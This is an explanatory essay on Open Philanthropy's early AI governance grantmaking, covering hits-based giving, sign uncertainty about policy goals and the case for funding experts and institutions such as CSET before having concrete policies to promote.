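# Why Open Philanthropy funded AI governance capacity before it had policies to recommend

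## Who was Open Philanthropy, and what did it want from AI policy?

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation that advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on how to give away most of their fortune. It began funding work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in 2015. Over the next six years it also paid for research groups, scholarships, career advice and a think tank at Georgetown University, hoping to improve how governments and companies would handle AI. It began this spending before it had a programme of policies to promote. As late as 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the work, wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that he and his colleagues had no concrete list of the intermediate goals they wanted to advance.

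### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any kind of giving, and Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, became its partner. The partners renamed the venture the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became a separate company on June 1, 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that the split was partly to protect reputations. Open Philanthropy did "significantly more debatable work" than GiveWell, and he did not want one to damage the other's standing. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), having by then helped Tuna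 and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

The new company was an LLC, an ordinary limited liability company, and this has some bearing on policy. As Karnofsky explained, a private foundation would have brought a tax deduction on operating costs, but it would also have limited the time staff could spend on recipients outside the usual charitable tax category. The LLC left room for grants to advocacy groups and, in principle, for political contributions. So the caution that Open Philanthropy later showed about AI policy came from its staff's judgement. Its legal form would have let it back people with specific demands. (Strictly speaking, the company only recommended grants, and Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund paid them.)

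### Hits-based giving

In venture capital, a few enormous successes pay for many failures. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) proposed running philanthropy on the same principle, including funding projects "more than 90% likely to fail". The principle relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy illustrated it with two grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so it prevents 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths in expectation. A donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either grant.

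Karnofsky's favourite precedent was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on better crops, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. One success in ten such attempts would still be a good return. He conceded that examples like this may suffer from survivorship bias, since it is unclear how many projects failed for each famous success.

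Under this approach, staff could make a grant without strong evidence, the agreement of most experts, or a written case that would persuade outsiders. Program officers argued for grants in internal documents, which other staff later adapted for publication. The public grant pages therefore don't fully explain why grants were made, and a brief or bland rationale on one may not reflect the full internal case.

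Much also depended on who ran a field. At an event in December 2017, Karnofsky said that if asked for the strategy in a given cause, he would first name the person running it (transcript in GiveWell 2018). He also described a "50/40/10 rule" that program officers generally followed. Half of the dollars in a portfolio should go to grants that the final approvers, then Karnofsky and Tuna, could personally defend. Another 40% could go to grants they merely found plausible, and the last 10% was almost entirely at the officer's discretion.

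A funder that practices hits-based giving can accept grants that achieve nothing much more easily than grants that do damage. In AI policy, Open Philanthropy's staff often could not tell whether reaching a goal would help or harm, a problem Muehlhauser called sign uncertainty.

### The weight of future generations

The other idea behind the AI grants was longtermism, the view that effects on people who may live far in the future deserve great weight in deciding what to do now. At the same 2017 event, Karnofsky considered a grant that helps prevent a disaster that would have derailed civilisation. A donor could count the beneficiaries as the seven billion people then alive, or as everyone who might ever live, which he put at seven trillion trillion. On the larger figure, even a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs almost anything else a philanthropist could fund.

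Karnofsky did not treat the matter as settled. He expected to divide the money among several philosophical positions, and Open Philanthropy went on funding malaria nets and campaigns on behalf of caged hens. But it was fairly clearly moving towards longtermism. In its review of 2017, Open Philanthropy tentatively expected to recommend large sums for "long-termist" work, though it admitted this work was less ready to absorb money than its other causes. Muehlhauser's 2020 post placed the AI grants in the longtermist part of the portfolio. A funder with money in reserve and few projects to spend it on has an obvious reason to develop people and organisations that could use it later, and this probably helped make field-building attractive.

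### Transformative AI and the 10% estimate

Open Philanthropy's concern was with a kind of AI that did not yet exist. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, named it "transformative AI" and defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that any one of three developments would satisfy:

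- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI systems that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks making up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The term is looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. A system could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. Muehlhauser later gave the extreme example of narrow software that automates parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and so causes an unintended nuclear war, which would be an impact on the required scale. This breadth is awkward for policy because a definition based on consequences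 does not specify which machines, companies or uses a law should address.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly but not highly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He said himself that the evidence was thin. He cited a survey of leading AI researchers by Müller and Bostrom in which the median respondent saw a 10% chance of machines matching people in most professions by 2024, but he suspected that the answers were off the cuff. He relied more on long technical conversations with three friends, the researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

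The 10% forecast still influenced Open Philanthropy's priorities and its choice of grants. Karnofsky wrote that without it AI would probably still have been a focus area, though a lower priority. Daniel Dewey, the program officer responsible for AI risk in 2017, said in a talk that year that a major test for any project was whether it would be useful if general AI arrived within about 20 years. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the estimate "felt very bold at the time" and counted it among early views that now looked accurate or even conservative. They were leaders of the organisation judging its own forecast, and it is hard to show that a 10% forecast was too high or too low. Still, developments since then have fit the forecast better than the view of those researchers who thought general AI was centuries away.

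### What the 2016 post wanted from policy

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post by Karnofsky, is the fullest early statement of what Open Philanthropy hoped to do about advanced AI. Karnofsky expected AI to be beneficial on the whole and worried mainly about two dangers. One was misuse, where an authoritarian government or a terrorist group gains an enormously powerful tool. The other was accident, where a capable system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. He could point to technical problems related to accidents that researchers might start on at once, but he was much more tentative about policy.

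He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", because existing systems did considerable good and posed few risks, and because rules might drive research underground or abroad. He was wary even of paying people to discuss misuse, because anyone with a grant to work on a danger has an incentive to draw attention to it, and more attention could lead to premature regulation.

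Karnofsky still wanted to work on policy, because AI risk had already attracted so much publicity, some of it exaggerated, that governments might act at the wrong time whatever Open Philanthropy did. He wanted to support institutions that could offer credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if their advice for the foreseeable future was to do nothing. These institutions would think through different scenarios for transformative AI, consider how governments, companies and individual researchers should respond in each, and work with AI researchers to identify signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. He thought they could start with nearer-term questions, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance.

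Open Philanthropy favored institutions over policies from the start, but its reasons changed. In 2016 Karnofsky leaned against regulation. By 2020 Muehlhauser was asking whether tighter rules would reduce or increase catastrophic risk, and he left the question open.

Muehlhauser also defined AI governance as the "norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions (not just governments)" that will affect what AI does to society. He wanted to fund research into what good governance would be and practical work to get good ideas adopted. Grantees did not have to share his interest in transformative AI, as long as their work seemed likely to improve the outcome. Open Philanthropy could therefore support people whose own concern was defence or great-power competition.

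### A field with few people in it

In 2017 Washington had little AI policy work for a funder to join. Dewey told his audience that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". Technical safety had a natural home in university machine learning departments, but he knew of no equivalent for strategy and policy, which called for some mixture of geopolitics, global governance, the history of technology and a working knowledge of AI. His team was talking to government groups and think tanks and making a few experimental grants to see who was productive. When someone asked about AI and employment, he said he did not know whether self-driving trucks would provoke a reaction from the US government and would like to fund people to find out. Karnofsky had described a similar gap a year earlier, with only a handful of organisations studying the risks, most of them tied to effective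 altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Both men were looking for people concerned with transformative AI, so they may have undercounted officials working on narrower problems such as driverless cars.

### The money and the people

In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million in grants on AI risk, out of well over $100 million across its own causes and about $90 million more through GiveWell. Criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare received about $20 million each. Most of the AI money was a single grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Another $6.5 million went to technical safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley and Stanford, leaving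 about $3.5 million for everything else, including policy.

Governance was either a large or a tiny part of the 2017 programme, depending on how one counts the OpenAI grant. Muehlhauser later guessed that between 35% and 90% of the grant, or $10.5 million to $27 million, had in effect supported governance. That seems high, since Good Ventures noted when it announced the grant that OpenAI's work was mostly technical research. Perhaps the estimate reflects the board seat. Muehlhauser called such figures "just guesses" and said that they played no official part in budgeting. The commitment to governance was clearer the following year, when the largest AI recommendation was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank at Georgetown, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

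Karnofsky led the organisation through these years and left in April 2024. Dewey was in charge of AI risk as a whole in 2017. Muehlhauser is the central figure on governance. He joined in 2015 after serving as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. He began at Open Philanthropy as a research analyst, working on subjects ranging from forecasting to animal consciousness. By 2021, he described AI governance as the work "which I lead" (Muehlhauser, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*). Open Philanthropy deferred heavily to the person in charge of a field, so his reasoning is the best available evidence of why the governance grants took the form they did.

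That reasoning, and the thinking it grew from, is on record in a fairly small number of documents:

- 2016: Karnofsky's posts on hits-based giving (April 4), on transformative AI and its timing (May 6), and on AI risk as a philanthropic opportunity.
- 2017: the page explaining the OpenAI grant (March), Dewey's talk, and Karnofsky's remarks at the GiveWell event (December 4).
- 2018 and 2019: the annual reviews of the preceding years.
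- 2020: Muehlhauser's account of the governance grants, written for a general audience on Open Philanthropy's behalf.
- 2021: Muehlhauser's longer essay for readers familiar with longtermism, which he presented as his personal view.
- 2025: Berger and Oehlsen's retrospective, written with the benefit of hindsight.

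## Why did it think few policy recommendations were safe to make?

Open Philanthropy's staff held back from recommending AI policies mainly because they could not tell whether the available policies would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Karnofsky had an early version of this worry in 2016, when he wrote that it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good". He feared premature regulation, and he also feared that alarming publicity would make AI researchers hostile to any discussion of risk. So he preferred work that looked useful in many different futures. Over the next five years the doubt spread from regulation to nearly every goal a government might adopt, and people outside Open Philanthropy shared it.

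### The consensus Flynn reported in 2017

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn reported a "wide consensus in the community" against proposing concrete AI policy prematurely. Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. He wrote in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, for people who wanted to work on AI policy but were finding little to do in the field yet.

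Flynn listed questions he thought nobody could answer. Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser? Should there be a national AI laboratory, or more government money for AI research? How should governments regulate autonomous weapons? Should developers face strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for accidents? He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and competition law might be harmful and that greater corporate concentration might be good. He found these arguments very counter-intuitive. One possible argument is that a single dominant company has less reason to cut corners on safety than five companies competing with each other.

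Flynn also thought mistakes would be hard to reverse. Advocates who have just won a law cannot easily return and ask for its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. His case for waiting depends heavily on this, because if policies were easy to reverse, trying one and watching the results would be a good way to learn.

Flynn thought governments could already act on three recommendations: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, that governments run joint research projects in fairly neutral countries, with open membership. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who read the draft, was doubtful about going further. He pointed out that people agreed arms races were probably bad but didn't know how best to avoid one. A big joint project might leak information or politicise the subject. Governments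 could instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection, but that would have drawbacks too. The first three recommendations were robust largely because they were vague, so an official who accepted them would still have had to choose among specific measures that Flynn and Brundage considered too uncertain to recommend.

Flynn's essay is better evidence of what people around Open Philanthropy thought than of what Open Philanthropy itself thought. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were among twelve people he thanked for comments, and he said that none of them should be taken as endorsing it. They clearly knew the argument by 2017, but the acknowledgement doesn't show that they accepted it. The post as a whole is now labelled "No longer endorsed", with no particular claim singled out. The consensus was Flynn's impression of a small community, and some of its members objected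 in the comments. One, who claimed an inside view of Washington, argued that confidence in any AI policy would stay low however much research people did, and that delay had downsides too.

*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career guide, supported Flynn's view. It told newcomers to spend their first few years learning about the issues, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It cited the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take the same step alone. Suppose ten advocates are considering whether to lobby for a licensing rule that would in fact do slight harm. Each estimates its value imperfectly, and any of them can act alone. Whether anyone lobbies for the rule then depends on the most optimistic of the ten, even if the other nine judge it correctly.

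### What Open Philanthropy said in 2019 and 2020

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy announced $55 million over five years to launch CSET. One reservation on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, was that government involvement in AI, especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". CSET might prompt such regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. Open Philanthropy added that the grant could also be premature because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, which made it hard to give useful advice.

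Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly because it believed CSET shared its caution. It also expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly, and it thought the effects of any action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. This is close to Karnofsky's position in 2016. In early 2019, Open Philanthropy still leaned against regulation and mainly feared that governments would act too soon.

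By December 2020 Muehlhauser no longer expressed that leaning. In Open Philanthropy's post about its governance grants, he wrote about intermediate goals, meaning things one could achieve sooner that should improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI. He said it was difficult to know which of them would clearly help, and gave two examples.

Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also increase the risk by favouring developers in countries with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach to technology. Faster AI development might speed up economic growth and so make politics more positive-sum, meaning one group could gain without another losing. But it would also leave less time to develop and test the technical and political safeguards that transformative AI will need.

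The two examples are connected, although Muehlhauser did not say so. Regulation often slows development where it applies, so someone who does not know whether slower development is better will also have trouble deciding about regulation. The same is true of research subsidies, immigration rules for engineers and many other policies that affect the pace of AI.

### Sign uncertainty and its arithmetic

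Muehlhauser used "sign uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, as distinct from doubt about whether a campaign will succeed. A grant that fails to achieve a good goal wastes money, but a grant for a harmful goal does more damage the better the grantee is at the job.

He showed the effect on a grant's value with two imaginary grants of $1 million, measured in units of some social benefit:

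| | Chance of −100 units | Chance of no effect | Chance of +100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can succeed or achieve nothing | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Can also do harm | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |

The expected benefit in the second row is (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 20. Both grants have the same chance of success, and the riskier one is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. But moving 20 percentage points of probability from "nothing" to "harm" doubles the cost per unit of expected benefit. If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, the expected benefit would be zero.

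This is why hits-based giving did not lead Open Philanthropy to fund many policy campaigns, even though the approach tolerates failure. Muehlhauser said he was proposing only normal cost-benefit analysis.

The same figures may explain why he would want research first. A funder who could learn in advance that a grant would do harm would decline it, and the expected benefit would return to 40 units. Knowing for certain whether the grant would help or harm would therefore add 20 units, as much as the risky grant is worth without that knowledge. Real research would cost money and be far from perfect.

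But 20 units is still more than zero, so sign uncertainty of this size doesn't imply that a policy campaign would do harm on balance. Muehlhauser claimed only that it often pushed a goal below the benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy hoped to reach on average. Open Philanthropy was still working out what that level should be for its longtermist grants. Its choice of goals therefore depended heavily on a threshold it had not settled, and some of the goals it passed over may have been worth pursuing by a less demanding standard. It could set a demanding standard because it could save the money for better opportunities later.

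The numbers were also invented for illustration, and the post contains no comparable estimate for a real policy. Muehlhauser did report encountering sign uncertainty more often in governance than in some other areas, such as grants to machine learning researchers for technical safety work. He suspected that the examples he listed of governance work he admired had improved the odds of a good outcome, but presumably only by a very small amount in each case. Even for these, he typically had some doubt about whether the effect was positive or negative.

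His own later changes of mind suggest that the doubt was real. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and government funding for AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected both to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he said that more analysis could change his mind again. Government research funding was one of the questions Flynn had called unanswerable in 2017. If Open Philanthropy had paid for a campaign for it in early 2022, the person in charge of the grant would have mildly regretted it within about a year.

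### Disentanglement research

Flynn thought the solution was what he called disentanglement research, meaning work on a subject so new that researchers have not yet agreed on its basic concepts, questions or methods. He made up the term for the occasion, and the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki later gave it an entry. His model was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had brought many people to the subject. Flynn had tried this kind of research himself and failed. He said he could recognise good examples of it, much as he could appreciate a great novel, but had no idea how people produced them.

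Ben Garfinkel, another reader of Flynn's draft, gave a more usable example. Researchers could ask which paths AI development might plausibly take and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or a sudden breakthrough might take it from roughly its 2017 level to better than human at nearly everything. People who pictured this differently had trouble even explaining their views to one another, because terms such as "artificial general intelligence" were so vague. Garfinkel wrote that with a good classification of scenarios, researchers could begin to say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

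Flynn expected disentangling to produce questions that ordinary researchers could study. Their answers would give a strategic direction, and concrete recommendations would follow. Large numbers of people could then work on getting those recommendations adopted. Until then, he considered policy work mostly stalled.

*The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of the field that was online by January 2022, describes a similar sequence, from strategy research through plans and policy drafting to advocacy and implementation. It also gives examples of how the findings of strategy research could change the later work. If transformative AI is coming soon, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising. If progress comes in a sudden jump, only a few companies or governments will matter, and most of the value lies in influencing them. The overview adds that later work can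 also inform earlier work, since people learn about a policy by trying to get it adopted.

One commenter on Flynn's post doubted the whole method. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic fields, and the commenter thought people learn about such complex organisations by observing them and working in them. Ten clever effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment, the commenter argued, would "hallucinate some nonsense" that somebody with years of experience could refute in minutes. On this view, the field needed people who knew institutions from the inside more than it needed another Bostrom.

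This objection seems right about many questions. Whether a licensing rule would drive AI developers abroad, for example, depends on how companies choose locations and how agencies enforce rules, and better concepts will not settle that. The objection seems less right about questions such as whether a machine much more capable than people can be made to do what its designers want, which no amount of time in a government department will answer. Flynn had already advised most of his readers to seek influential positions in government and elsewhere. The objection mainly changed the reason for that advice, since they would now be going there to learn which policies were good as well as to be ready to promote them. By 2021 Muehlhauser had accepted much of this, and he recommended that people who wanted to do strategy research should usually first gain experience in an important government or a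 leading AI laboratory, ideally both.

### Three bottlenecks in 2021

Muehlhauser's personal essay of July 2021 was gloomier than the official post of seven months before. He said Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find governance grants good enough to let it spend as quickly as it wanted. He put this down to three bottlenecks:

- **Few longtermists.** Muehlhauser guessed that the world held a few thousand people who would call themselves primarily longtermist. (He had estimates of about 6,500 active effective altruists, of whom 40% in one survey ranked the long-term future first, which comes to 2,600.) Far fewer had the skills and interests for AI governance.
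- **Little strategic clarity.** Nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth the money, or which would do more good than harm.
- **Research that was hard to delegate.** It was difficult to define projects that would clarify the goals if the people doing them were not themselves thinking as longtermists.

Each of these problems made the others worse. A funder short of longtermists can hire other people, and most of the governance money had gone to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, had no sympathy with longtermism and may never have heard of it. But to hire them for advocacy, the funder has to know what they should advocate. It could pay for research to find out, but outsiders would tend to approach the questions from a different angle, so the research also needed the scarce longtermists. In a minority of cases, the research could also be dangerous to share.

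He based his view of strategic clarity on hundreds of hours of conversation with other "veterans" of the field. They disagreed about which goals would do net good, and also about more basic matters:

- whether the danger to humanity's survival is lower if AI progress is faster or slower;
- whether people could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with existing kinds of methods, or in other words get it to share human values;
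- by which paths AI is most likely to lead to catastrophe, or to an extremely good outcome.

He thought there might even be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more veterans. He found the problem worse in AI than in Open Philanthropy's longtermist work on pandemics. He thought consensus and clarity probably go together, but he did not think a funder needed expert consensus before acting.

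This is good evidence of what the person in charge of the grants believed and how much effort he had put into the question. It is more limited as evidence about policy, because the veterans were a small group and judged goals by their effect on humanity's long-run survival. Aviation safety experts, for example, also disagree about big questions but still recommend that airlines report accidents. Disagreement about whether AI should go faster rules out some policies but not others, and each policy would need to be checked separately.

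### Were good goals really so hard to find?

A commenter on the 2021 essay, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, thought that hardly anyone had worked seriously on intermediate goals. The commenter expected such work to leave visible traces, such as lists of candidate goals, descriptions of possible near-term futures, comparisons of options and tabletop exercises, but had seen very little of this. When asked about gaps for a possible project, researchers at several of the field's main institutions had repeatedly said that policy research was not happening and was a job for some other organisation.

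The commenter also claimed that goals had been fairly easy to find. One goal was for the people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions when the time came. In the commenter's view, more specific policies followed from it: governments should set clear lines of responsibility when the military buys software and AI, and experts should shape any regulation, which should specify outcomes.

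Muehlhauser replied that little such work was going on at any one time, but that over the years there had been a fair amount which nobody had published. It had usually failed to convince people who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. He added that the veterans did not agree even on goals like making government generally smarter about AI. Some sceptics thought that goal harmful, while others merely thought it would not be very important. (The commenter objected to this paraphrase, since officials need good incentives and room to act as well as knowledge.)

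This exchange is hard to judge from outside because Muehlhauser's evidence was private. His reply does explain why he and the commenter saw the same field so differently. But outside experts cannot correct or improve unpublished work, and the commenter wanted the field to learn from such experts, including people who do long-term planning in forestry or risk management. If private memos kept failing to persuade a small circle, it would have been reasonable to try publishing some of them.

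Muehlhauser's reply also shows that uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm was only part of the difficulty. A sceptic who says that better-informed officials would not matter very much is objecting that the benefit is too small, not that informing them could do harm. On this goal, Open Philanthropy's spending was closer to the commenter's view than to the sceptics', since it was already paying for training and advice for governments, at CSET and elsewhere.

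### Proposals that others were making

Nor was the field short of proposals. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was a policy paper on the opportunities and risks of AI, though the foundation has since marked it as out of date. By the time of *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, its author could point to a range of more specific ideas:

- governments should commit to keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons;
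- governments should monitor AI development;
- the European Union's planned AI Act should take account of advanced future systems as well as existing ones;
- developers should adopt practices that let outsiders verify their claims about their systems;
- AI researchers should follow norms on publishing work that others could misuse.

Brundage, who had doubted in 2017 that detailed proposals would prove robust, was the first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Open Philanthropy funded some of the organisations doing this kind of work, including the Future of Humanity Institute and CSET, so its caution did not stop its grantees from developing policies.

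The overview was cautious too. It said that most policy work should aim at general capacity to deal with problems as they arose, while people pushed for "obviously good specific ideas" when they appeared. The nuclear proposal is probably the closest to such an idea. Muehlhauser had used the automation of nuclear command as an example of how narrow software could cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how a commitment against it would raise the risk from AI. His reservations about the example were that philanthropic money might have little effect on the problem, and that even a larger nuclear war might not matter much to the very long-run future. A reader who gives more weight to people alive now would find the proposal much more attractive than he did.

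The proposals for the AI Act point to a gap in the argument from sign uncertainty, because a person can be quite unsure whether Europe should regulate AI and still be fairly confident that, if it does, some versions of the law are better than others. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, and it was reasonable not to know. But the European Commission had drafted its law anyway, so anyone who could comment on the draft was choosing between a law that took advanced systems into account and one that ignored them. Badly chosen wording could still do harm, for instance by making it harder to pass better rules later.

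## Why pay for capacity before knowing what to use it for?

People and institutions take years to develop, and nobody knew how much warning there would be before governments had to make big decisions about AI. That is the best reason for Open Philanthropy to have spent some of its governance money early, rather than waiting until research or events showed which policies deserved support.

Muehlhauser's 2021 advice to longtermists contains the fullest version of this argument. It has four steps:

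1. Nobody yet knows which policies would improve the outcome of transformative AI.
2. People may find out later, through research or by watching how AI develops.
3. Credibility, experienced staff and working institutions take many years to build.
4. So it makes sense to build them now and choose the policies later.

He was giving career advice in a personal capacity, and Open Philanthropy said less about timing in its official 2020 post. It described field-building as a way to find and support capable people who wanted transformative AI to go well. It added in a footnote that much of its work also aimed to build institutions, professional networks and methods of credentialing. The four steps explain such grants well, but Open Philanthropy did not give them as its reason in the post.

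### Preparing for a crunch

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had made a more general case for preparation in 2014. He pointed out that the value of work on risks to humanity's survival depends heavily on when people do it. Work aimed directly at a distant danger may be misdirected, because much about the danger is still unclear. Recruiting and training are worth more early, since people who join early have time to improve and to bring in others. It is also easier to set the direction of an effort while it is small than to change it once the effort is large. Ord recommended more of this preparatory work over the following decade.

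Muehlhauser used "AI crunch time" for a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. He thought that if one came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected national security officials and a few technology companies to make many of the key decisions. He advised building credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service, and continuing to study how to use it.

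He said he would not argue for these dates, and the range is too broad to plan a career around. Someone who took his advice in 2021, at 25, would be 29 at the start of the range and 64 at the end. He also warned that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time and be hard to recognise.

Flynn had called this "preparation for mobilization" in 2017. He worried that the basic research might take so long that little time would remain to act on it, and that the field would then need many skilled people at short notice. He advised people to seek influential jobs, especially in the US federal government and even if the odds were low, so that they would be in place by then.

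One reader of Flynn's draft wrote that the field desperately needed new institutions, but that nobody could know which ones to build before answering more of the basic questions. Capacity is never completely general. A think tank in Washington is of limited use if the important decisions happen in Brussels or inside a company, and an expert on competition law cannot quickly become an expert on chip manufacturing. A funder that builds capacity still has to guess what governments will need, although its guess can be less specific than if it were backing a bill.

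### Research as a way of training people

If the aim is to be ready for later decisions, research can be valuable even when nobody acts on its conclusions. Allan Dafoe explained this with an "asset-decision model" in *AI Governance* (2020). Dafoe led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford research group that Open Philanthropy supported.

In this model, research produces assets that a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state can later draw on when making an important decision. A written answer to a question is one such asset. Others are technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, competent advisers, and the authority and connections those advisers need to be heard.

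Dafoe contrasted two ways of valuing research. On the "product model", a funder pays for the answer, as it would pay for COVID-19 vaccine research to get a vaccine. On the "field building model", most of the value comes from how the work develops the researchers and their field, as they learn the subject, gain standing, meet one another and train junior colleagues. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product.

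That figure is a rough personal estimate from someone whose own group depended on grants for such research. Researchers could also use it to justify papers that turned out to be of little use. Dafoe partly guarded against this by arguing that funders should still award grants mainly on the quality of the research. Governments do much the same with basic science, choosing projects on their merits while justifying the budget by the experts and businesses it produces.

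His main example was international control of AI, in case military competition over it becomes dangerous. He predicted any blueprint written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much depends on which countries are involved, how they see the danger and which parts of AI development anyone can control. But he thought he learned a great deal from trying to write one, and quoted Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". GovAI similarly described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions.

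Dafoe supported this with the example of the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see the danger of an arms race early. Even so, the negotiations depended on details nobody could have predicted, from disputes over Eastern Europe to the personalities of Truman and Stalin. The most serious American plan needed the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, nearly stopped the plan, and Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly.

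Dafoe concluded that a field needs adaptable experts with trusted access to people in power. The nuclear example supports his view that early blueprints are useless, but it gives less support to his view about experts. Bush and Oppenheimer had about as much access as scientists ever get, and international control of nuclear weapons still never came about.

### The Nunn-Lugar Act

Open Philanthropy began its 2020 post with a happier nuclear story. When the Soviet Union started to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities, many of them under severe financial pressure. Even a tiny fraction of the weapons could have done enormous damage in the wrong hands.

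The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing proliferation, which produced *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report by Ash Carter and others. Shortly before it was published, Carnegie's president arranged for the authors to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect". He and Lugar brought in other senators and built a consensus within three or four weeks. Later that year they introduced the bill, which Carter had helped to draft.

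The resulting programme gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific help to dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Open Philanthropy quoted Joe Biden, then president-elect, who had called it the most cost-effective national security spending in American history.

Muehlhauser wrote that he was using the act only as an example of how governing a technology can greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He was not suggesting that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. He added that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as important in AI governance, but was willing to take that risk.

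The story is also weak evidence for paying for capacity before having a policy. Carter and his colleagues went to the senators with a proposal, joint action with the Soviets to secure the weapons, and it was clear without years of research that terrorists should not get warheads. Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, according to another of the post's footnotes. The foundations may have sped up and improved the law, but a similar law might well have passed without them.

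The episode does support the claim about timing. Three or four weeks is far too short to train an expert on Soviet nuclear command or to earn a senator's trust. Carter could help write the bill immediately after the briefing because he already knew the subject and someone had arranged for him to attend.

### Fields that were ready when their moment came

A better test would be a field that grew before anyone knew how governments would use it. Muehlhauser looked for historical precedents in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which examines how philanthropists tried to enlarge young fields of research or advocacy. He chose cases partly because they resembled the field of AI risk in mid-2016, and he expected to apply the lessons to that field first. Open Philanthropy also lists a case study by Paul Rubinson on philanthropy's role in nuclear threat reduction.

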